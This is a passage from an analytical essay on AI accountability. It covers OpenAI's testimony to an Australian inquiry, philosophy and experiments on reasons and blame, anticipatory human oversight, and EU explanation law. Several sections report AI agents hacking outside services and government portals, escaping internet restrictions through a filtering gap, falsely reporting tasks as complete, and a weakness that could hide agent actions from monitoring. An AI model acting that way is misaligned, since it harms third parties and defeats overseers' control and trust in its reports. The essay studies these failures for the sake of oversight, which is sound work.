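Kwon's clearest answers concerned the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he told the committee OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that these reasons did not justify what the company did. Explaining why he owed this answer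 does not require a theory of strict answerability, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks and could have telephoned.

The breach itself is a harder case. Kwon acknowledged that it "should not have happened", called it accidental, and described new precautions, including real-time monitoring that raises an alarm if a model in training misuses the internet. On Kiener's account, this is a good part of what OpenAI owed, and Kwon could offer it without explaining how the model came to misbehave. But a full answer would also cover the precautions OpenAI had taken before June. If it could easily have installed the same alarm in the spring, the breach was accidental only in the sense that nobody intended it, and somebody may have been at fault for running the tests without one.

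It is also unclear how far Kwon could speak for the people whose choices led to the breach. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon's answer was still worth having because a senior executive, unlike the bank's night supervisor, can state the company's reasons and commit it to changes. Goetze would say that an employee can have reason to apologise for what the company did even if he had no direct part in it. But only the people who set up the tests, or someone they have told, can say what they expected the model to do when it couldn't find its figures.

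The committee could question Kwon only because OpenAI had reported the breach. He agreed with a suggestion that the government might never have found out about it without the company's email. If Kiener is right, OpenAI owed Australia an answer from 18 June, but for nearly three months the government did not know it could demand one.

Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This fits Kiener's claim that a person can answer for a harm before she can explain it in detail. In August, OpenAI could have told the government that its model had entered the portal and that the company was still working out how. It could have provided the technical explanation later.

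## Can the system answer for its own decision by giving reasons?

Jason Kwon answered to the Australian committee for what OpenAI's model had done. A bank might prefer to let the system answer for itself, by handing complaints to a chatbot built on a language model. If the customer who went without her medicine asks why the bank froze her account, the chatbot might reply that it found the payment unusual, that it takes access to medicine seriously, and that it will be more careful with pharmacies in future.

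If the manager had written the same words, the customer could have asked her what "more careful" meant, and complained if the bank froze another pharmacy payment the next night. It is much less clear that the customer can hold the chatbot to anything it says.

### Stating a reason and standing behind it

In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later books, the philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that a pipe is made wholly of copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is aluminium. If others challenge her, she owes them reasons. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave. The child has said the right sentence without understanding what follows from it, so nobody needs to take his word for it.

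Applied to machines, this account leads to the following argument:

1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So a machine can't assert anything, including a reason for its decision.
4. Its output can count as testimony only if a person vouches for it.

Philosophers who accept the argument say that machines create a testimony gap as well as a responsibility gap. In the bank's case, no one vouches for the chatbot's explanation of why the customer's account was frozen until someone at the bank is prepared to defend it.

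The message can still be useful as evidence. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby. An investigator could use the chatbot's message in the same way if she had checked how often such messages were right. But if the message turned out to be wrong, she could only conclude that it was unreliable, whereas she could accuse the manager of carelessness or lying for giving a wrong explanation.

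The first two premises may use "responsible" in different senses. Machines probably can't be responsible in the sense of deserving resentment, but asserting something might require only that others can challenge the speaker and that the speaker will defend or withdraw the claim. Language models do some of this. If the customer points out that she has used the same pharmacy for years, the chatbot may well withdraw its claim that the shop was unfamiliar. One could therefore say that it makes assertions in this limited sense. But it faces no consequences for being wrong and can't change the bank's policy, so its assertions wouldn't give the customer the answer she wanted from the manager.

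A person can vouch for the chatbot without a complete account of how it works. She might have watched it for a long time and found it reliable, and her colleagues might have good reason to trust her judgment. But she stays responsible for what she vouches for, and she can't escape that responsibility by saying "the machine said so". A bank could also treat an employee as vouching for messages she has no way to check, which would be unfair to her.

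### People misreport their reasons too

People's explanations of their own choices are often wrong, so demanding more of a machine may seem unfair. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of people chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

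Some of those denials may have been true. If position had made no difference, about 25 per cent would have chosen the pair on the right, so position perhaps accounts for 15 of every 40 people who did, though the experiment can't show which 15. But anyone who said that her pair was better made than the others was mistaken, whatever caused her to choose it.

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked for their reasons. In three rounds, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the switches at the time, or at most 26 per cent counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.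 Many of the others explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

Zerilli and three co-authors drew on research of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They point out that much human judgment rests on intuition and unspoken hunches, and that people invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Yet we accept the reasons a doctor or judge gives without asking for a full account of what happened in their brain. They conclude that demanding such an account from a machine would be a double standard.

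This is a good objection to the view that human explanations are always faithful. It also supports a modest standard for machines, that their explanations should be about as good a guide to the decision as a person's would be. But it compares human and machine explanations only as sources of information. A manager who misremembers her reasons can still owe the customer a justification, while a chatbot might not owe one even if it has a perfect record of the model's workings.

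### Do stated reasons guide later conduct?

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that the double-standard argument overlooks what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will probably call her inconsistent. She knows this, so she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Even if she was wrong about why she rejected the first applicant, lack of experience may become her actual reason for rejecting the next.

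Peters cites two follow-ups to the experiment with the faces. In one, researchers showed the same pairs again, and people who had defended a switched face tended to choose it. In the other, researchers misled people about their answers to questions on political policy. Many accepted the false answers as their own, and the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

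These studies support the idea that giving reasons changes people, though they measured what people chose later, not whether they chose it for the reasons they had stated. The change can also be undesirable, since some participants ended up defending political views they had been tricked into holding.

An ordinary explanation program has no such effect on the model it describes. In Peters's example, a program reports that a model predicts reoffending from a person's age, when the model actually uses ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The explanation will stay false until a programmer notices, because it cannot make the model start using age. Peters adds that developers have a reason not to let a simple explanation control a complicated model. The model would lose whatever accuracy its complexity had brought, and they might as well use the simple rule.

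He also thinks explanations phrased as reasons can mislead people. We learn as children to trust those who give reasons, partly because we expect them to act on those reasons. The bank's customer may likewise trust a chatbot that says it will be more careful, although the fraud model that will screen her next payment is a separate program and never receives the message.

Part of Peters's case for human explanations is weaker. He argues that people rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, which suggests that most people act consistently with the reasons they give. But the people affected by decisions seldom see enough decisions to notice a pattern. Defendants in Virginia could not have discovered from their own hearings that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's,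 and he knew of no experiment comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

His contrast is also less sharp for the language-model agents of 2026. He had in mind two programs, one that decides and one that explains. An agent can do both, and the text it has written affects what it writes next. Suppose an agent reviewing the bank's payments notes that it released one because the customer was buying medicine. If that note is still in its context when the next pharmacy payment arrives, the agent may release that payment too. Many agents can also save notes for later sessions, and a developer can train a model on explanations it gave earlier. The feedback that Peters found missing is therefore possible.

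But an agent can be affected by a reason it has stated and still not act consistently with it. In the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, many agents had written that the company was outside their task, yet the attack went ahead anyway. The effect may also be short-lived or limited to one copy of the agent. If the bank runs a thousand copies, one copy's note doesn't affect the others unless somebody has arranged for them to share it, and it stops working when somebody deletes it.

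A researcher could test this fairly directly by having agents explain a decision, deleting the explanations for some of them, and then giving every agent new cases in which the stated reason and the real cause of the first decision would lead to different choices. If the agents that kept their explanations followed the stated reason more often than the others, their reasons would be regulating their conduct in something like Peters's sense.

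A positive result would make agents more predictable, but the customer would still need a way to enforce what the agent had said. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. An agent could answer a regulator's questions, though perhaps unreliably. The regulator could order the bank to switch the agent off, but the bank would bear the loss. Only the people who train the agent and set its task can permanently change its behaviour, so they are the ones answerable if it does not do what it said it would.

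### The case for blaming AI systems

Even if a system can't stand behind its reasons, there might still be some point in blaming it. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that there is in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, meaning that they act on something like beliefs and goals. They say we have a reason to blame such a system if blame would still serve enough of its useful functions, though other reasons may outweigh this one. They leave open whether any AI system could be blameworthy.

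They don't think blame could make a machine suffer for what it did, since current systems probably have no experiences, and they doubt that such suffering would be valuable anyway. But they think blame could do several other things:

- It could change the system's behaviour, if engineers adjusted the system in response to people's complaints or designed it to learn from them.
- It could start a conversation among people about what went wrong, even if the system couldn't take part.
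- It could register a protest and show the victim that others were on her side.
- It could help people manage their dealings with the system, for instance by relying on it less.

In Altehenger and Menges's main example, a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who protest against the car stand up for themselves, whether or not it can understand them. Altehenger and Menges compare this protest to condemning American slaveholders, who are long dead and can neither hear the condemnation nor reform.

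The comparison shows that blame can have a point when its target can't respond, but it doesn't show that the target needn't be responsible, because the slaveholders were responsible for what they did. Condemning them would be odd if they had been no more responsible than a flood, however much it helped the people who joined in. Relying less on a system that has failed doesn't obviously involve blame either, since people stop using an unreliable kettle without blaming it.

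One might also object that it is wrong to blame something that isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges reply that the wrong usually lies in hurting someone who doesn't deserve it, and that blame probably can't hurt a machine. They seem right about fairness to the machine, but people who resent it might still be making a mistake.

They give more weight to the worry that blaming the system could let its designers off too easily. They reply that this may sometimes be a good enough reason not to blame the system, but that in some cases no person is blameworthy, and in others the victim may need immediate support when the person at fault can't be reached. For example, if a robot waiter serves white customers first, another diner might rebuke it to show solidarity with the people it passed over.

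The diner could show the same solidarity by calling the manager, which would be more likely to get the robot changed. Much the same is true of the fast car, because somebody chose or accepted its priorities. Protest seems to need a machine as its target only when nobody can be found who contributed to what the machine did. Even then, the customer could call the freeze unacceptable without blaming the fraud model.

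### Whom people blame

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on how people assign responsibility. The researchers turned the COMPAS scores of 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, into recommendations to grant or deny bail. In the first experiment, 200 people read about a judge who followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge. In the second, 194 people read about decisions that an AI program or a human judge made alone.

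Each person saw eight cases, four with a human and four with the program, and learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. They then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 to 3. The table shows the average rating for the human minus the average for the program, after statistical adjustment.

| Statement | Adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
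| Has the authority to achieve the aim | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has this as its task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure the aim is met | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Caused the outcome | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Participants attributed more authority, skill and duty to the humans than to the program, but the differences in blame, causation and compensation were too small to distinguish from chance. They agreed most strongly with statements that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself, and when the program decided alone, they expected this of the program as much as of a judge.

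The result on blame supports only limited conclusions. Participants assigned little blame to anyone, and their ratings depended more on the decision than on who made it. They gave roughly one point less blame for denying bail than for granting it. They were also mostly young and liberal Americans recruited online. Most importantly, the statements concerned only the program or the human in its place, so participants could not blame the developer or the court. A person who agrees that a program deserves some blame may think that its developer deserves far more.

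### Do explanations move the blame?

In 2022, Lima and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations may make a system look like something to blame. When we blame people, we respond partly to the reasons they acted on, so a system that offers reasons may look as though it acted on them. It may also seem more capable, and people tend to blame those they think could have prevented a harm. Attention could then shift away from the developers. Explanations can also give a false impression of control, which might move some of the blame to the people affected.

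Experiments support some steps in this argument. Earlier studies found that people blame machines, that they blame other people more when they think the harm was intended, and that they often rely too much on a system's recommendations. But the 2022 paper contains no experiment, and the claim that adding an explanation shifts blame was a conjecture.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha later tested part of this idea in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants. Whether a system could explain itself made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its designers or its users. Their blame of the machine depended most on whether they thought blame was a suitable response to a machine at all. The first finding counts against the idea that explanations in general draw blame away from developers. The studies did not measure whether explanations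 draw blame towards the people affected. A chatbot that apologises in the first person might also have a stronger effect than a description of an explainable system.

There is better evidence that people misdirect blame in another way, towards the human operator nearest the machine. Madeleine Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the aircraft to pilots who had little practice in flying it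 by hand at that height. In both cases, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes.

Elish's evidence consists of case histories, which show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. The operators had also made real mistakes, as the safety driver in Tempe did, so the complaint is only that they carried too much of the blame. Similarly, in an experiment published by Awad and colleagues in 2020, participants blamed the driver more than the automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

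Version B has no operator in this sense, because nobody can stop the freeze. But the bank could easily create one afterwards by printing the night supervisor's name under the chatbot's messages. Customers would then direct their anger at her, and she would have to defend reasons that she didn't give and can't check.

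## Does explaining one decision change who is responsible for the next?

The explanation of the pharmacy freeze comes a day too late for the customer, but before the fraud model screens later payments. From it, the manager learns something about late payments to pharmacies that she didn't know the night before. If she has the authority to change the model or switch it off, that knowledge can help make her blameworthy for the next freeze.

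The two-histories argument doesn't rule this out, because by the second night the manager with the letter knows more than the manager with the burst pipe. An explanation can therefore contribute to a ground of responsibility, though only for later decisions. A manager who learned of the same problem from a stack of complaints would be in the same position.

### From 20 wrongful freezes to 400

Suppose a bank's model makes 200,000 decisions a month about payments by students from abroad. The managers estimate from formal complaints, which few students file, that 1 decision in 10,000 is a wrongful freeze, or 20 a month. Then an engineer explains one student's frozen deposit and finds that the model treats a new payee and a foreign address together as a sign of theft. Her explanation doesn't contain an error rate, but she now knows which payments to check. She checks them and finds that 1 decision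 in 500 is a wrongful freeze, or 400 a month.

The model hasn't changed. If the rate was steady, it wrongly froze about 2,400 accounts over the previous six months, when the managers expected 120. Blame for those freezes depends on whether the managers should have checked their figure sooner. They can no longer plead ignorance about wrongful freezes in the coming month.

Reasonable care may now require more of the bank's managers. Suppose the model freezes 1,000 of these accounts a month, and the bank could instead hold each suspicious payment for ten minutes while an analyst reviewed it. The reviews would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. If only 20 of the freezes were mistaken, the bank would spend more than eight hours of an analyst's time for each honest student it spared, compared with 25 minutes if 400 were mistaken. The managers could perhaps have defended refusing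 to spend eight hours per student, but it is much harder to defend refusing to spend 25 minutes. Someone might still think the bank should have reviewed the payments even to spare 20 students, since a student who can't pay a deposit may lose the room.

The managers also need time to confirm the finding. At 400 wrongful freezes a month, a week's delay means about 93 more, but switching the model off for that week would let real thefts through. In the meantime, they could hold suspicious payments without freezing the accounts. If they change nothing because the relevant committee doesn't meet for another month, they are responsible for choosing to wait.

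If learning about a fault adds to a manager's responsibility, a bank that explains its decisions takes on responsibility that a less curious bank might avoid. The less curious bank doesn't avoid much, because anyone who runs a model on 200,000 payments a month ought to check some of the results. But if one bank looks harder than anyone could reasonably demand and finds an obscure fault, it has to act, while its competitor can carry on without blame. This difference seems morally right, since only the first bank's managers know how to prevent the harm, but it gives banks a reason not to look too hard.

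### If nobody read the explanation, or it was wrong

Suppose the bank had automatically produced an explanation of every freeze, and nobody had read them. Even if 1,000 explanations a month were too many to read, the managers could have had someone check a sample. If 400 of the 1,000 freezes were wrongful, phoning ten customers picked at random would have given that person more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one honest student. The calls would have been necessary because a list of features doesn't show whether a payment was honest.

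A mistaken explanation can excuse the people who relied on it, but usually not for long. Suppose the engineer wrongly blames the hour of the payments, and the bank stops the model from using it. If the managers had good reason to trust her, they may be blameless for the next month's freezes. But if she was right, wrongful freezes should fall. If the managers count again and find 390, they know that the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If they don't count, they are to blame for not knowing.

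An explanation might also make a sound model look dangerous, leading the managers to suspend it and allowing thieves to empty some accounts. The managers would not be to blame for acting on the best evidence they had, provided they tested that evidence as soon as they could.

### Setting the rules before an agent acts

It is harder to learn from one decision to the next when an AI agent takes thousands of small steps, each of which may look harmless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that a person should oversee such an agent largely through what she does before and after it acts. (Baum also worked on the argument about Herbert, and Kiener is the philosopher who holds that the careful lorry driver owes an answer.)

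Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every reply, so she sets out in advance what it is for, what it may do, which considerations should guide it, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she inspects the record of what it did, including the justifications it produced, and revises the rules.

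Over one week, the agent declines several meetings. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, for instance because the slot was taken. But the people refused are mostly students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students but has never written this down as a rule. She notices the omission when she reads the week's record, which is too late to help those students, though she can still correct it for the following week.

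Baum and colleagues think the technology has to make three things possible. She must be able to state her rules as reasons that allow exceptions, because a closed list would miss cases she hadn't foreseen. She must be able to compare the record with those rules and see patterns across many actions, so a million justifications that only a machine can read would not be enough. Her revisions must also take effect reliably and soon enough to matter. The bank's model would fail the last requirement if the developer could correct it only by retraining it once a year.

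They also argue that someone who oversees an agent in this way is already doing what her responsibilities require:

1. A person's role can give her a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions.
2. The rules she sets for an agent spell out what her roles require of her.
3. When an agent does the work, she guards against those harms by setting, checking and revising its rules.
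4. So when she oversees the agent properly, she is carrying out her duty.

They adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what someone is responsible for after a harm depends on what she had a duty to do before it. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, we should ask whether the research leader's rules protected confidentiality well enough and whether she checked the record as often as the risk called for, not whether she foresaw that particular email.

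### Four constellations of responsibility

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations, which they call constellations:

- **A reasonable agenda.** The person set sensible rules and inspected the record carefully, but harm happened anyway. She owes an answer, under Kiener's strict moral answerability, but isn't to blame.
- **Negligence.** She set poor rules, skipped the record, or failed to revise the rules when she should have. She is at fault and may deserve blame.
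- **Architectural failure.** She did her part, but the technology didn't translate her rules into a form the agent could use, or didn't make the agent follow them. The company that provided the technology has to answer.
- **Many agents or many principals.** Several agents interact, or several people share the oversight. Baum and colleagues set these cases aside.

The constellations can overlap, and then the person and the provider each owe a full answer. A person's position can also change from one week to the next. If the research leader could not reasonably have foreseen that the agent would turn students away, she has an excuse for the first week. If she then reads the record but does not change the rules, and the agent turns more students away, she is negligent, even though the agent is behaving as before.

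Failing to read a record usually counts as negligence too. But if the system produces records that no one could realistically read, Baum and colleagues treat this as an architectural failure that the provider has to answer for.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and their technology can't support it, nobody should deploy them until it can. They think current agents probably fall short. They cite a study in which some live agents reported a task as complete when it wasn't, which would undermine any inspection that relied on such reports.

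This sounds stricter than Baum's earlier paper, which allowed self-driving cars that are clearly safer than human drivers. The two may be compatible, because a car's maker can set limits in advance and revise them after a crash, even if nobody can intervene during one. The same goes for version B of the bank's model. Running a system that nobody can stop in the moment may be permissible if people can set its limits and correct it between decisions. Others may learn from the first round, but the people harmed in it still bear that harm. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft rules in simulations or isolated test runs, which helps only if the tests stay isolated.

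### Control that exists only on paper

A company could write rules, keep logs and hold regular reviews without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could produce this illusion of control. They reply that three features of the proposal would help people recognise the illusion, though they don't claim that these would prevent it. Rules that state reasons look different from a compliance checklist, an inspector who looks for patterns does more than file records, and the person in charge remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork.

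The reply is only partly convincing, since a company can write plausible reasons as easily as it can tick boxes. Their definition of control suggests a better test, because under it a system responds to a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. The research leader can change her rule about students and see whether the agent starts accepting their meetings. If it doesn't, the rule wasn't affecting its decisions. An outsider would need access to the agent to run the same test, and the people it has turned away seldom have that.

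### The pauses of August 2026

The AI companies' experience in 2026 is a hard test for this account because Baum and colleagues leave out institutions and groups of agents, and OpenAI is an institution that runs many agents. OpenAI both builds and uses them, so an architectural failure and a failure of oversight lead back to the same company. But we can still ask what its staff should have learned from one incident before the next.

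OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for their results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) also reported the pause and noted that the models had hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name.

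OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring and began to isolate riskier work more strictly from the internet. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff now had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

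An account of one company's failure can change what another company's managers ought to check. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

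Anthropic's post also gives real examples of records that went unread or misread. The company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. In training, automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so models kept training on those tasks longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents.

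Reading a sample isn't careless in itself, since ten telephone calls would have exposed the bank's problem, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, someone who reads 100 transcripts at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one that did. Before July, Anthropic might have thought this acceptable. In a September follow-up, it said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had added tests for it. If a similar incident happens in future, Anthropic can't use the lack of warning as an excuse again.

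### Was the September incident a repetition?

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got round its internet restrictions during an information-search task in training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

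There is a good case that the company was more at fault this time. After July, its staff knew that agents would look for ways out of an isolated environment. Yet in its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI still assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The controls OpenAI had described in August were designed so that one compromised part would not by itself open a route to the internet, but in September a single gap was enough to open one. OpenAI afterwards added blocks at two independent layers.

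The response was also slow. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule covered this kind of alert, they took five times as long as it allowed. Staff had already let a test continue after an alert in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

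US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, citing a *Time* report that an employee had said "related incidents have been happening for a while". If that is true, the company had more warning than the public record of July suggests. But the remark is second-hand and doesn't establish what those incidents were or who knew about them.

However, the September failure differed from July's. In July, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and OpenAI's staff didn't notice for days. In September, one agent sent questions to a chatbot, the monitoring raised an alert, and a person stopped the run. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls the incident less severe than earlier ones. OpenAI says its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply repeating the mistake of rewarding agents for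 breaking out. The company still decided not to resume training that model. Anthropic had warned in August that future incidents might have different causes from those already seen.

Both sides can be right, because they describe the failure at different levels of detail. OpenAI's staff may not have been able to foresee that particular gap. But they could foresee that an agent might find some gap, which was specific enough to act on by adding a second barrier and making sure that an alert stopped the run. The case for greater fault is stronger for the slow response than for the gap itself. That case would be weaker if the staff had tested the automatic stop thoroughly and it failed for a new reason, but outsiders can't tell from the company's account whether this happened.

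Simply counting incidents can mislead, because a company may not discover them in the order they happened. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. An incident in June can't be evidence that the company ignored a lesson from July, even if the public learns of it much later. The same caution applies to the figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

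OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these, barred internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. The results show that the company was now looking for gaps it couldn't name in advance, but because the search succeeded, they also raise the question of why its August testing had not found those gaps.

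METR and Redwood Research separately reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs. Whoever approves the next large training run will know this beforehand. If another agent escapes through an unfamiliar gap, the person who approved the run may still not be to blame for the gap, but will find it much harder to excuse a run that nobody stops for two and a half hours.

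## What does the law require to be explained, and does liability depend on it?

If the bank is in the European Union, the customer who went without her medicine may have a legal right to an explanation even if nobody at the bank was at fault. She might also be able to claim compensation. Her right to an explanation depends largely on whether a person or a program made the decision, while compensation under the main EU rule on harm from software depends on whether the software was defective.

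### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

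Version B makes decisions of this kind. Losing access to her money for a night probably affects the customer significantly enough, though a court might think otherwise about one failed payment. If the bank relies on its contract with her, an employee has to review the freeze when she asks, but can do so the next morning. Article 22 therefore doesn't force the bank to turn version B into an advisory system.

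Payment law is stricter about timing. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank that blocks a card because it suspects fraud must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, so a letter the next day may be too late. The bank does not have to explain if doing so would compromise security.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighed her data, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate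 Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

One of the Court's reasons was that somebody has to be able to explain the score. As Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* summarises it, if only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency wouldn't have to tell the applicant about the logic behind the score, and the lender generally wouldn't have that information to give.

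SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when an analyst approves her own bank's recommendations. But the EU's data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that token human involvement isn't enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst with two seconds per case would probably not meet that standard.

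The SCHUFA test measures something slightly different from control. As with judges, how often a loan officer agrees with the scores doesn't show whether she examined the applications, so a court would also have to look at how she worked.

### What the customer can ask to know

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU considered how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

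According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Dun & Bradstreet owed the claimant an explanation of the procedure and principles it had applied. It didn't have to hand over its algorithm, and she would probably have learned nothing from it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

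A company could abuse this by choosing a convenient counterfactual. If the student's bank mentioned only the new payee, he would have no reason to suspect that his foreign address had also counted against him. The bank would then arguably fail to meet the Court's requirement that he be able to challenge the decision.

The explanation also has to match how the company produced the score, so a plausible story that merely fits the score would not be enough. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the Court's demand for an account of how the company obtained the result of the "actual" profiling.

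A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. It must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The bank's letter omits how the facts it lists affected the score and what would have prevented the freeze. Under this ruling, the customer could reasonably ask for more, but not for the managers' reasons for choosing version B.

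### Logs, oversight and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, such as hiring or assisting judges. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Developers and deployers generally must keep these logs for at least six months. Such a log could show the score Herbert's hiring system gave April, but Article 12 doesn't require it to show the reason for that score.

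Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. Herbert needs this kind of help before he rejects April. A stop button is less useful when a decision takes effect at once, because pressing it prevents only later decisions.

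Article 86 gives April her own right to ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers advisory systems, so it applies even if Herbert considered the system's output and then made up his own mind. However, the explanation comes too late to affect what Herbert knew when he decided.

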